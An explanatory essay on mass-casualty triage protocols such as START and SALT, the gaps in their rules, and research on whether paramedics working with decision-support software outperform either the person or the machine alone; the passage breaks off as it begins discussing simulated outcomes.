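# Human–machine decision support when rules are incomplete: testing whether the team decides better, and who stays responsible

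## Where triage rules run out, and what decision support adds

In mass-casualty triage, responders sort injured people by priority because there are too many to treat at once. On 22 May 2017 a bomb exploded in the foyer of the Manchester Arena, in England, as families were leaving a pop concert, killing 22 people. The public inquiry's official report, Manchester Arena Inquiry (2022), counts 237 people with physical injuries, 91 of whom had serious or very serious injuries. For the first 40 minutes, Patrick Ennis was the only paramedic on the scene. He told the inquiry that he had not realised the scale of the incident until he saw it, and that it was "not appropriate" for him to treat casualties immediately (BBC, *Manchester Arena Inquiry*).

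On an ordinary call, an ambulance crew does all it can for the patient in front of it. In a mass-casualty incident, the aim shifts to the best outcome for the greatest number, as Lerner and colleagues (2008) explain in *Mass Casualty Triage*, a review of the existing triage systems. A lone paramedic who stops to treat one person leaves everyone else unsorted, and one of them may be bleeding to death for lack of a tourniquet. Armies developed triage for battle casualties, and civilian ambulance services later adopted it. Few civilian responders ever do it outside a drill, and when they do they have seconds for each casualty, so they work from short written protocols.

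The protocols do not settle every case. One proposed remedy is decision support, in which a machine provides information or advice and a person decides. What such a machine could add depends on where the written rules fail.

### START and SALT

The best-known protocol is START (Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment), which dates from 1980s California. Kahn, Schultz and Miller (2009), in *Does START Triage Work?*, call it the de facto national standard in the United States. The responder works through a few checks and stops at the first one that settles the colour of the tag. FPnotebook, an online medical reference, gives the order:

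1. **Walking.** Anyone who can walk gets a green tag ("minor").
2. **Breathing.** If a casualty is not breathing, the responder repositions the airway. If breathing still does not start, the tag is black; if it does, the tag is red ("immediate"). A casualty who was already breathing, but faster than 30 times a minute, also gets red.
3. **Pulse.** The responder feels for a pulse at the wrist, or presses the skin and watches how quickly the colour returns. No pulse, or a delay of more than two seconds, means red, after the responder has dealt with any bleeding.
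4. **Obeying commands.** A casualty who cannot follow a simple command gets red. One who can gets yellow ("delayed").

CHEMM's *START Adult Triage Algorithm*, a US health department page, defines the triage colours. Red casualties need attention within minutes, or an hour at most. Yellow casualties may have life-threatening injuries but should remain stable for several hours. Green casualties should remain stable for days. Black casualties are "expectant", meaning they will probably die and should get pain relief and comfort.

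SALT (sort, assess, lifesaving interventions, treatment and/or transport) came later. Lerner and a committee of emergency physicians, surgeons and ambulance officials found nine existing systems, judged that none had enough evidence to become a national standard, and combined their best parts into a new one. The responder begins by calling out to the whole crowd, telling people who can walk to go to a set place. The responder then assesses people who lie still or are obviously bleeding heavily, followed by those who can wave or move with purpose, and finally those who walked.

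Before tagging each casualty, the responder then gives any quick lifesaving treatment they have the training and supplies for, such as applying a tourniquet or opening the airway. According to the flowchart in Mayo Clinic's *SALT Mass Casualty Triage*, a casualty who is not breathing after this is classed as dead. The responder checks whether the others obey commands or move purposefully, have a pulse in a limb, breathe without distress, and have any heavy bleeding under control. If all four are true, the casualty is "minimal" if the injuries are only minor and "delayed" otherwise. If any is not, the responder must decide whether the person is likely to survive "given current resources", and tags them "immediate" if so or "expectant", with a grey tag, if not.

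The grey tag depends on more than the patient's condition. A man with a severe head injury who is breathing but does not respond may well be tagged red if there are sixteen ambulances for thirty casualties, but may be tagged grey if there are four. Lerner and colleagues wrote that the definition should change with the size of the incident, the resources, and even the responder's training and comfort with using the category, so responders are meant to use judgment when they apply it. A first responder who does not feel able to make the decision can tag the man red and leave the question to someone more senior.

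### Four ways a rule can be incomplete

Triage rules do not cover every case. START is not meant for children, as Kahn and colleagues note, so a paramedic who knows only START has no rule to apply to an injured five-year-old. (JumpSTART was made to fill this gap.) SALT covers children, but its designers concede that it works only where all the casualties are in one place at one time, which rules out a large biological attack whose victims turn up at different times and in many places. Some gaps are much smaller. As worded by both CHEMM and FPnotebook, START covers breathing rates above 30 and below 30, but not exactly 30. Kahn and colleagues found a patient with that rate among the casualties of a 2002 train crash in California. The paramedics chose red, but the hospital records later put the patient in the green group.

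Vague terms are harder to patch. General words have clear cases and borderline ones, where the wording does not settle the matter and somebody has to choose. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), called this "open texture". His example was a rule against vehicles in a park, which plainly covers a car but may or may not cover a bicycle or roller skates. Hart argued that even careful drafting leaves such cases, because people who write rules cannot foresee every combination of circumstances and so have not decided what they would want in the ones they missed.

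SALT's phrase "minor injuries" also has clear cases and borderline ones. A grazed knee is minor and a severed leg is not, but a broken wrist could be classed either way, and perhaps should be classed differently in a bus crash than in an earthquake. In *Tabletop Application of SALT Triage to 10, 100, and 1000 Pediatric Victims* (2020), McGlynn, Claudius and colleagues had raters apply SALT on paper to records of injured children from a trauma centre. The researchers expected that larger incidents would push more children into both "minor" and "expectant", the two categories that depend on a subjective question. As the number of victims rose, the raters agreed less and called more injuries minor, but their use of "expectant" stayed about the same. This is only one paper exercise, but it suggests that "minor" can cause more trouble than "expectant", even though it sounds more innocuous.

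Sometimes two triage rules conflict. In START, CHEMM's definition of black covers anyone unlikely to survive given the injuries, the available care, or both, but the steps lead to black only when a casualty is not breathing. A woman with an unsurvivable head wound who is breathing 36 times a minute is therefore red by the steps and black by the definition. A larger conflict is between the usual policy of sending the worst injured first and the usual aim of saving as many people as possible. *Development of an Anticipatory Triage-Ranking Algorithm Using Dynamic Simulation* argues that the policy defeats the aim when resources are scarce, because more people live if crews go first to less critical patients with better chances.

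Triage rules can also leave patients tied, as when ten people have red tags and the only ambulance has room for two. Lerner and colleagues acknowledge that most systems do not rank patients within a colour, although some will clearly need treatment sooner than others, and they left the order of transport for later work. New York City's fire department tried adding an orange category between red and yellow, which *A Modified Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment Algorithm* (2015) tested on a simulated collision of two trains. Extra colours reduce the number of ties but do not eliminate them, since a few hundred casualties still have to share five or six tags.

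### Missing facts are a different problem

It is easy to mistake an incomplete rule for a missing fact. In the dark, a responder cannot see how fast colour returns to pressed skin, and in the cold the test is misleading. The rule is clear in both cases, but the responder lacks the fact needed to apply it, which a better instrument would provide.

One Manchester survivor may be another case. Responders first tagged her orange, and she lay on the railway station floor for two hours, and vomited, before her status became red. A crew then took her to an ambulance at once, and she had a 14-hour operation. The Manchester Arena Inquiry explains that a bomb fragment can leave a small wound on the skin and devastating damage beneath it. A device that tracked her condition, or showed what lay under her wounds, might have given responders grounds to tag her red sooner under the rules they already had.

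A useful test is to suppose that the responder knows every relevant fact and ask whether the decision is still open. Say a perfect forecast gives a casualty a 30% chance of survival if two paramedics stay with him for an hour. More sensor data can't settle whether he is "likely to survive given current resources", because that depends on what "likely" should mean here and how much of the crew's time one person may take up. Many real cases involve both missing facts and a choice of this kind. A better prognosis reduces the doubt about how to answer SALT's question and may break a tie, but someone still has to make the choice.

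### How accurately responders apply the protocols

Overtriage means tagging patients as more urgent than they are, and undertriage means tagging them as less urgent. Undertriage leaves a badly hurt person waiting, while overtriage fills ambulances and operating theatres with people who could have waited. Lerner and colleagues cite a review in which patients fared worse almost in proportion to overtriage, but Kahn and colleagues are more cautious about its effect on deaths.

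The broadest evidence on START is *METASTART* (2021), which pooled 32 studies. *Factors affecting the accuracy of prehospital triage application and prehospital scene time* (Carenzo, Gamberini and colleagues, 2024) covers ten years of full-scale START drills with actors as casualties. *The Ten Second Triage Tool* (Park, Vassallo and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer British protocol with police, firefighters and ambulance staff. This protocol does not require measuring pulse or breathing rate. The train-crash study by Kahn's group is the only one of the four based solely on a real disaster.

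| Source | Setting | "Correct" means | Correct | Too high | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *METASTART* | 32 studies of START | varies by study | 73% | 14% | 10% |
| Carenzo and colleagues | 13 START drills, 1,090 casualties | the tag START prescribes | 83.6% | 12.6% | 3.7% |
| Park and colleagues | 7 runs of one British drill, 259 tags | the category set in advance | 80.3% | 13.1% | 6.2% |
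| Kahn and colleagues | real train crash, 148 patients | what the hospital records showed | 44.6% | 53% | 2% |

Accuracy in the individual studies behind the pooled figure ranged from 27% to 99%. *METASTART* concludes that START is not accurate enough to be a reliable tool, but allows that the alternatives may be no better. Responders using the British tool took about 10 seconds per casualty, while an ambulance team using only the health service's older protocol took about 40. The two tools were about equally accurate.

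START scored much worse in the train crash than in the drills, mostly because correctness was measured differently. In the drills, a tag was correct if it matched the protocol or the designers' category. After the crash, Kahn and colleagues compared each tag with what later happened to the patient. Only two patients were red by that standard, and both were among the 22 people paramedics had tagged red. Red patients also typically reached hospital about an hour before the others. The system erred heavily on the side of caution, which is tolerable with 148 patients and many hospitals but might not be with a thousand patients.

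Missing facts and incomplete rules don't explain all of these errors. At the crash, seven patients had yellow or red tags although their records described them as walking, and START tags walking patients green. In the Italian group's drills, the actors wore cards with every vital sign required by the protocol, and responders still departed from it 16% of the time. Carenzo and colleagues suspect that clinicians were adding their own judgments. For example, overtriage was associated with a faster heart rate, which START ignores but doctors have long read as a warning sign. Raising a patient's priority for that reason is an error under the protocol, but it is far less clear whether it would have left a real patient worse off. Lerner and colleagues admitted in 2008 that the field had no accepted measure of a correct triage decision.

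### Information, advice, delegation and autonomous action

A machine can enter into all this in several ways, and a good deal hangs on which.

Decision support can supply information. For example, a clip on a casualty's finger shows pulse and blood oxygen, and the responder applies the protocol as before. Much of the work in the DARPA Triage Challenge, a competition run by the US military's research agency, is of this type. Such information helps when facts about a casualty are missing, but it doesn't fill gaps in the triage rules.

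Decision support consists of information and advice. The Sacco Triage Method, one of the nine systems that the SALT committee reviewed, gives advice. It is a computer program that turns a casualty's vital signs and the resources available locally into a numerical priority score. The responder sees the score and decides. In simulations by its creators, the method produced more expected survivors than START but took 45 seconds per patient instead of 30. However, Lerner and colleagues point out that the same experts helped build and test the method, and that the tests used trauma patients who had not been in mass-casualty incidents.

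Delegation is a different arrangement. Suppose a transport officer has forty red-tagged patients and six ambulances, and tells the crews to load them in the order the program ranks them. Her one decision is to let the program set the loading order. She can take the job back, but until she does, nobody is judging the individual cases.

With autonomous action, nobody at the scene hands the decision to the machine. If a drone reached a collapsed building before the crews and dropped its only tourniquet beside one casualty instead of another, it would be doing triage by itself.

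The line between advice and delegation is clear in principle but much less clear when a responder has ten seconds per casualty. If she accepts every suggested tag because she has no time to question any of them, she has in practice delegated the decision, even though it is still nominally hers.

Advice also differs from information because it can cover cases the rules don't settle. A program can rank two tied patients, or apply a single meaning of "minor" to a thousand people. It can do so only because someone has already filled the gap in the rules, by choosing a threshold or deciding how to weigh helping the worst-off against helping the most people. A score that looks like a measurement may depend on such a choice. DARPA's In the Moment programme makes the choice explicit by trying to build algorithms that set priorities as a trusted human decision-maker would.

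A machine's advice could therefore make triage more accurate or only more uniform, and could make triage worse if responders follow bad advice. Does a person working with a machine decide better than either would alone? Who is responsible for the decision when a casualty dies after being given the wrong tag?

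## Comparing the team with the person alone and the machine alone

Whether the team decides better depends on the comparison. Suppose an ambulance service buys a program that suggests triage tags, and its paramedics go from tagging 80 in 100 casualties correctly to tagging 83. The program has clearly helped, but if its suggestions were right for 85 in 100, the service would have done even better by using them unchanged.

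Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, give the two comparisons separate names. Write P for the accuracy of the person alone, M for the machine alone and T for the team. Then:

augmentation = T − P

synergy = T − max(P, M)

where max(P, M) is whichever of the two is higher. A team shows augmentation if the first number is above zero, and synergy if the second is. Synergy can never be larger than augmentation, because the better of the two partners is at least as good as the person. So a team with synergy always has augmentation too, while a team can easily have augmentation without synergy. Much of the literature calls synergy "complementarity".

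An experiment needs three arms to show synergy: people alone, the machine alone, and people with the machine. Many experiments leave out the machine alone. Without that arm, researchers can't tell whether the rise from 80 to 83 reflects a synergy of 3 (if the machine alone would have scored 70), minus 2 (if it would have scored 85) or minus 12 (if it would have scored 95).

No tagging program can open an airway or feel for a pulse, so in triage "machine alone" means treating the program's tag as final, for the same casualties, with a sensor or a helper supplying the readings. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) stresses that researchers should identify where a team's advantage would come from, such as different information or different objectives, and not assume that pairing two partners creates one. A paramedic's most likely advantage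 is that she can see a casualty's colour and hear him breathe. If the experimenters give her only a card with the same vital signs that the program receives, they remove that advantage, and a failure to find synergy is then weak evidence about real scenes.

Experimenters who use the better of the two sample averages as the benchmark set it slightly too high, because chance partly determines which average is higher. When samples are small and the person and machine are similarly skilled, this can make the team look a little worse than it is.

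### One hundred cases

Suppose a person and a machine each make a decision with two options about each of 100 casualties, such as whether the casualty should go in the first group of ambulances. Assume for now that each case has a known right answer. The person is right in 80 cases and the machine in 85, including 70 in which both are right.

| | Machine right | Machine wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
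| Person right | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Person wrong | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The person and the machine disagree in 25 cases. Each case has only two options, so one of them must be right whenever they disagree. The machine is right in 15 of these cases and the person in 10. If the team is right in 83 cases overall, its augmentation is 3, because it gets 3 more cases right than the person alone, and its synergy is minus 2, because it gets 2 fewer right than the machine alone.

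If the team keeps every answer on which both partners agree, it gets 70 cases right, and the rest of its score depends on the 25 cases where they disagree. A team that gets 83 cases right has chosen the correct answer in 13 of these. Always siding with the machine would have given it 15, so it has to choose correctly in more than 15 to beat the machine. Choosing correctly in all 25 would bring its total to 95, the maximum, because both partners are wrong in the remaining five cases.

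Getting 13 of the 25 disagreements right is barely better than chance. A team that settled each one by tossing a coin would get 12.5 right on average and score 82.5. That is an augmentation of 2.5 without any judgment, and it comes from mixing a weaker partner's answers with a stronger partner's. A gain over the person alone is therefore poor evidence that the person is using the machine well, even when the gain is real and worth having.

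### What a team needs in order to beat both partners

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, turn this sort of bookkeeping into a theorem. They assume a decision with two options, one of them correct, and a team that never overturns an answer on which both partners agree. They assume nothing about how the person thinks or how the machine works. Under these conditions a team shows synergy exactly when two things are true:

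1. When the final decision follows the person against the machine, the person is right more often than not.
2. When the final decision follows the machine against the person, the machine is right more often than not.

The team's answer differs from the machine's only when the person holds out against it, so the team's lead over the machine is the number of times she is right to hold out minus the number of times she is wrong to. Its lead over the person alone is the number of times she is right to switch to the machine's answer minus the number of times she is wrong to. Suppose the paramedic in the example is right to hold out in four cases and wrong in six, and right to switch in nine cases and wrong in six. Four minus six gives a synergy of minus 2, and nine minus six gives an augmentation of 3.

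If the machine alone decides better than the person alone, the team only has to meet the first condition, beating the machine, because it will then have beaten the person as well. That condition gets harder to meet as machines improve, because each error removed from the machine either takes away a case where the person could be right to keep her own answer against the machine's or adds one where she could be wrong to do so.

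Campagner and colleagues checked the conditions against seven datasets in which clinicians gave their own diagnosis, saw the machine's, and then made a final decision. The last column shows how often clinicians were right and how often they were wrong to keep their own diagnosis when the machine disagreed.

| Task | Clinicians alone | Machine alone | Team | Held out rightly / wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
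| Knee MRI scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 / 238 |
| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 / 102 |
| Endoscopy: bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 / 649 |
| Endoscopy: inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 / 350 |
| Endoscopy: ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 / 345 |
| Endoscopy: colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 / 251 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 / 9 |

All seven teams show augmentation, but only the last three show synergy, and in those three the clinicians alone were better than the machine. The other four teams did worse than the machine mainly because clinicians stuck to their own mistakes. In those four datasets, clinicians who were wrong when the machine was right switched only about a third of the time, while those who were right when the machine was wrong kept their answer about 86% of the time. Campagner and colleagues describe these four cases as a "dominance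 trap", in which a strong machine erodes people's readiness to correct it, but their own counts don't really support that reading.

The results in the table also call for caution. The machine was simulated in five of the seven studies, so its accuracy there doesn't show how accurate any real product is. The largest gain, on spinal X-rays, comes from a study of seven orthopaedists and only 12 images. Those doctors also broke the rule of keeping answers they shared with the machine, overturning 26 of them, 16 for the worse. With the machine's help they still did better than either the doctors or the machine alone, because their corrections gained more than the overturned answers lost. Campagner and colleagues give a more general version of the theorem for such cases, in which the net gain from corrections must exceed the net loss from overturned agreements.

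The theorem shows what a team must do, but not whether the team can do it. One limit is the overlap between the two partners' errors. If the person is still right in 80 of 100 cases and the machine in 85, but all 15 of the machine's errors fall among the person's 20, they disagree in only five cases. The machine is right in all five, so the ceiling drops from 95 to 85, and no skill in choosing between them would produce synergy. If the errors were instead independent, both partners would be wrong in about three cases and the ceiling would be about 97. A program that learned from paramedics' past tags might well make the same kinds of errors as they do, however accurate it was.

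*Tree-Based Formalization* cites a related result that Donahue and colleagues proved in 2022. In their model, a person and a machine together can't outperform the better of the two alone if one partner's error rate is no higher than the other's on every kind of case, or if each partner's error rate is the same across all kinds. For example, there would be nothing to gain from dividing cases by type of injury if a program matched paramedics on burns, crush injuries and blast wounds, but there would be if the program was better on burns and worse on blast wounds.

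The other limit is how well each partner can tell when it is right. Psychologists call this metacognitive sensitivity: a partner has a lot of it if its confidence is high when it is right and low when it is wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) shows mathematically that a less accurate machine with more of it can help a person more than a better machine with less. For an illustration, take a machine that is right in only 80 cases out of 100 but marks 25 cases as doubtful, and suppose that it is right in 70 of the other 75. A paramedic who accepts those 75 answers and decides the doubtful ones herself, at her usual rate of 80%, gets 90 right. A machine right in 85 cases that attaches the same confidence to all of them gives her no such help in choosing. (The illustration assumes that the cases the machine finds doubtful are no harder than usual for her, which is exactly the kind of thing a test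 would have to check.)

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) bring the two limits together in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* They study rules that combine the partners using only their answers and stated confidence, and assume that each partner's evidence follows a bell curve of the same width. In that model, no such rule can beat the better partner if the correlation between their errors is above a certain threshold. When errors are highly correlated, the partners mostly disagree when both are close to guessing, so their confidence is little use in choosing between them. In a test of 4,000 pairings of people with image classifiers, pairs below the threshold gained 4.2% on average, while pairs above it gained 0.3%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

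The direction of the result is more useful than the formula. Guo and colleagues' formula for the threshold is meant for partners barely better than chance. For two partners who are each right 80% of the time, it gives a correlation of 3.2, which is impossible because no correlation can exceed 1. The impossibility result also doesn't cover a person and a machine who discuss a case and reach an answer that neither had at first.

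Even when the person and the machine both give good confidence estimates, combining them can produce worse decisions than either would make alone. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves this for calibrated partners, whose probabilities come true at the stated rate. For example, of the casualties to whom a calibrated partner gives a 70% chance of needing surgery, 70% do need it. Any fixed rule that turns the partners' calibrated probabilities into a yes or no will do worse than the worst partner in some situation, unless the rule in effect always follows the same partner.

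A small example shows how this can happen. Thirty casualties may or may not need surgery within the hour:

- For 18 of them, the paramedic and the program both put the chance at 90%, and all 18 need surgery.
- For two, the paramedic puts it at 90% and the program at 40%. For another two it is the other way round. None of these four needs surgery.
- For the remaining eight, both put the chance at 40%, and four need surgery.

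Both partners are perfectly calibrated. Each gives 20 casualties a 90% chance of needing surgery, and 18 of them need it; of the ten given a 40% chance, four do. Either partner alone makes the right call for 24 of the 30 casualties. They disagree about four casualties, and the natural rule of siding with the more confident partner gets all four wrong, leaving only 22 right calls. Averaging the two probabilities gives the same result. Someone with a record of how the pair had done together would see that the partner who gives 40% is always right when they disagree, and would make 26 right calls by following that partner.

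Peng and colleagues think a team needs that joint record, which shows how the two partners' answers together relate to the truth, as well as a track record for each. Without it, the team would have to know that the partners' errors are independent, which nobody can generally guarantee for a person and a machine. Their theorem leaves one safe arrangement, in which one partner decides everything and the other overrides only when it is certain. Certain means a probability of exactly 0 or 1, so a paramedic who is 95% sure the program is wrong can't override it, but one who finds a casualty tagged black sitting up and talking can.

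### What the experiments have found

Researchers have by now run hundreds of experiments on people working with machines, on tasks from spotting fake reviews to writing code. To pool them, a meta-analysis needs a common unit, and the two main ones use Hedges' g:

g = J × (average of the team − average of the comparison) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average, and J is a factor slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples. If paramedics alone average 80 correct tags with a standard deviation of 10, and average 85 with a program, then g is about 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Researchers can use g to put accuracy, speed and quality on one scale, but it measures a gain only relative to the spread of scores. The same five extra correct tags would give a g of about 2 if the paramedics' standard deviation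 were 2.5.

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, all of which reported results for the person alone, the machine alone and the team. On average, teams did better than people alone (augmentation, g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person and the machine (g = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07), so they lacked synergy.

Team performance depended most on which partner was stronger. When people alone beat the machine, teams beat both, with a g of 0.46. When the machine alone beat the people, teams fell short of the machine by 0.54. Both patterns appear in an earlier study by Cabrera and colleagues, in two tasks with the same design and machine accuracy. In telling real hotel reviews from fake ones, people scored 55%, the machine 73% and the team 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the machine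 73% and the team 90%. People gained more from the machine's help on the reviews than on the birds, 14 points against 9, but still scored below the machine on the reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust their own answer. This explanation is plausible, but their analysis did not test it.

Synergy also depended on the type of task. It averaged minus 0.27 on decisions, where people chose from a fixed set of options. It averaged 0.19 when people created something, such as a text or an image, although that figure on its own could be due to chance. Triage is a decision task, so it falls in the less promising group. More than 95% of the systems were decision support, where the person made the final decision.

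The machines in those experiments were mostly simple classifiers and are arguably now out of date. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a meta-analysis released in October, addresses much of this concern because it covers only generative AI and has almost no studies in common with the earlier work. It pools 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Teams did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 effect sizes with a machine-alone arm, however, teams did worse than the better of the two partners working alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18).

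| | 2024 meta-analysis | *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | mostly not generative AI | generative AI only |
| Team against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Team against the better partner | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Effect sizes behind the last figure | 370 | 171 |

So far, newer machines have not changed the pattern. The two intervals overlap and the tasks differ, so the table does not establish that teamwork is getting worse. When Vaccaro and colleagues dropped eight outlying experiments from the second analysis, its synergy figure shrank to minus 0.20. Only 54 of the 451 experiments included a machine-alone arm and so bear on synergy, and those 54 may not be typical of the rest.

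In *AutoAnalysis*, as in the earlier study, people gained more from the machine when it was the stronger partner. Teams that divided the labour, with the person and the machine handling different parts of the task, showed more augmentation and more synergy. Explanations from the machine were associated with more augmentation, whereas in 2024 they had made no significant difference. Vaccaro and colleagues tested the moderators one at a time and did not correct for the number of tests, and experiments that used a division of labour may have differed from the others in many other ways. These results are therefore hypotheses for new experiments.

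Results also varied widely around both averages. I² estimates how much of the variation between results is real rather than due to chance in sampling. For synergy, it was 97.7% in the first meta-analysis and 93.8% in the second. Some teams show strong synergy and others do badly, so the average of minus 0.35 does not predict how a particular team of paramedics will perform with a particular program. The augmentation figures have a further weakness, because smaller experiments in both meta-analyses reported larger gains over people alone, as would be expected if small studies with disappointing results tended to go unpublished. The synergy figures showed no clear sign of this pattern.

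*AutoAnalysis* is unusually limited in that AI agents did almost all the work. They searched 15,495 records, read abstracts, judged full papers and extracted the numbers, and they will repeat this as new papers appear. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each step themselves, in what they call a sanity check. They also had an agent built on a different company's model audit samples of 30. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers, and found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size. This is reassuring about the extracted numbers, but much less so about relevant papers the agents never found or errors both models would make. As in the 100 cases, an auditor adds little if it misses the same errors as the first agent. The agents also included only peer-reviewed papers in English, and because peer review is slow, many of the machines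 in those papers will be older than the ones now on sale.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) raise a different challenge in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They went back to the 74 papers behind the 2024 result and found that the typical experiment was a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether an answer was right, which makes it hard to learn when to trust a machine. Only ten papers included feedback. In experiments where the machine explained its answers, synergy was minus 0.31 without feedback and 0.30 with it, but the second figure rests on just 24 effect sizes and its interval includes zero. None of the studies varied feedback deliberately, so the comparison shows only a correlation.

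If Berger and colleagues are right, the poor average results partly reflect how researchers ran the experiments. But triage is a poor setting for this remedy, because most responders never work at a real mass-casualty incident, and those who do rarely find out what happened to the people they tagged. They would have to learn in training, from cases whose outcomes the instructors already know.

In a well-known trial, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half worked with GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, and half used only their usual reference sources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a median diagnostic score of 76% with the model and 74% without, a difference small enough to be chance. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model alone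 scored 92% on the same cases. Comparing only the two groups of doctors would have suggested that the model does little for diagnosis, but its score alone suggests that it is a strong tool the doctors were not managing to use. Written cases favour the model, however, because someone has already examined the patient and chosen what to write down.

Comparable evidence on triage is scarce. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published up to October 2025, found that most concerned interpreting diagnostic tests, and fewer dealt with screening and triage. Most of the studies reported that teams did better, but they defined "better" inconsistently and usually measured short-term performance on a task instead of what happened to patients. The best guess, based on evidence from other fields, is that a triage team will probably do better than paramedics working alone, but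 probably not better than the program alone if the program is more accurate than the paramedics.

### Whether synergy is the right goal

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, argue that synergy should not be the test of whether a team has succeeded. Patients and regulators want to know whether a decision comes from a reliable process, meaning one that usually gets such cases right. A history of synergy is some evidence of reliability, as are proper validation, trained users and a system for catching errors, but none of these is decisive by itself.

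Synergy is not necessary for reliability, they point out, because no team can beat a machine that is never wrong. A person who always deferred to such a machine would be part of a perfectly reliable process with zero synergy. They acknowledge that counting a tie as success would fix this case. Synergy is not sufficient for reliability either. If a person and a machine are each right in 55 cases out of 100 and together in 60, they have a synergy of 5 but are still wrong too often to be trusted with casualties. A good average can also conceal a group for whom the team does worse, such as children.

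Then there is cost. Ferrario and colleagues imagine a forensic laboratory in which a certified examiner and a voice-recognition tool nearly always agree. Working together adds a sliver of accuracy, but each extra round takes up the examiner's time, and she has to document it well enough to survive cross-examination, while court cases pile up. They propose to subtract the cost from the gain:

net gain = synergy − λ × cost

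Here λ (lambda) is the improvement an institution demands for each unit of cost. Suppose that consulting a program adds 15 seconds per casualty, as the Sacco method did in its creators' simulations, and that the team makes four fewer errors per 100 casualties than the better partner alone. One responder would then spend 25 extra minutes per 100 casualties and make 0.16 fewer errors for each extra minute. A service that required at least 0.2 fewer errors per minute, or one every five minutes, would reject the program. Another service, with more responders and less bleeding to control, might accept it.

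Ferrario and colleagues also advise regulators against making synergy a legal requirement, and a hypothetical example supports their advice. Paramedics who are right in 80 cases alone might choose between two programs. With the first, which is right in 85 alone, they are right in 83. With the second, which is right in 75 alone, they are right in 82. The first team's synergy is minus 2 and the second's is 2, so a service that had to show synergy would buy the second program and make more mistakes.

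These are good reasons not to make synergy a target, but much weaker reasons not to measure it. A synergy of minus 2 means that keeping a person in charge of the final decision leads to two fewer correct decisions in every hundred, and people who set the rules for triage ought to know that even if they are willing to accept the loss. For a tagging program, the measurement also takes little work, because the program's suggestions are already on record and the experimenters only have to score them.

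Vaccaro and colleagues, who did most to popularise the stricter test, accept augmentation, meaning that the team beats the person alone, as the right measure where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation. If an ambulance service may not let a program assign tags by itself, it has to choose between paramedics with the program, who score 83, and paramedics without it, who score 80. Among several programs, it should choose the one with which its paramedics score highest, regardless of synergy.

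That argument holds only where the constraint can't be changed. A law that forbids automatic tagging settles the question for a service, which can't change the law, but legislators can, and they need the third arm to judge whether they should. Practical constraints can also be temporary. If the program can't act alone because only a paramedic can take the readings it needs, a cheap wireless sensor might remove the obstacle within a year or two.

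Vaccaro and colleagues also note that in high-stakes work people may be worth keeping because they prevent rare but terrible errors, even if they add some minor ones, and they suggest weighting errors by severity. In the 100 cases, the machine alone made 15 errors and the team made 17. Suppose that five of the machine's errors and two of the team's left a dying casualty to wait, and that all the rest sent someone to hospital too early. If one error of the first kind counts as much as ten of the second, the machine's errors add up to 60 and the team's to 35. The team does better whenever an error of the first kind counts more than about 1.7 times as much as one of the second.

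## Scoring decisions that have no single correct answer

Giving some errors more weight than others still assumes that everyone agrees which decisions were errors, and in triage they often don't. Suppose the last ambulance can take only one of two casualties, a man and a woman, to hospital for early surgery. Early surgery would raise the man's chance of surviving from 5% to 25% and the woman's from 50% to 80%. A paramedic who wants to save as many lives as possible sends the woman, because her chance rises by 30 percentage points and his by 20. A paramedic who puts the worst injured first sends the man. Both paramedics are competent and have the same facts, so scoring one of them as wrong penalizes that paramedic for their values.

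When a decision has no single correct answer, accuracy measures agreement with whoever wrote the answer key. If that person wants to save the most lives, a program whose choices favor the same goal will look accurate, and paramedics who follow it will seem to improve when only their priorities have changed. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem with 62 triage scenarios. Each offers several plausible choices, and the correct one depends on values such as whether a patient's own blame should count. A language model can then be scored on how well its choices match a given set of priorities.

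Decisions should not be scored by who lived, because a good decision can end badly. The woman has a one in five chance of dying after surgery, and her death would not make sending her a worse decision. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988) that people find it hard to judge a decision separately from its result. Their participants rated a doctor's decision to operate more highly when they read that the patient had lived than when they read that he had died, although the doctor had known the same things in both versions.

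A fair score therefore depends on what the responder knew or could have found out in the time available. Luck evens out over many cases, but nobody sees what would have happened if the ambulance had taken the other casualty, and somebody still has to choose which outcomes count. There are at least five ways to score decisions under these conditions.

### Simulated outcomes

A simulation can run both choices many times. It needs records of real patients, a rule to test, and an assumption about what happens to patients who go without treatment. Much of the detailed work concerns ventilators, the machines that breathe for patients, because hospitals wrote rationing rules for the COVID-19 pandemic but rarely used them. Researchers therefore know how patients fared on ventilators, including those a rule would have refused.

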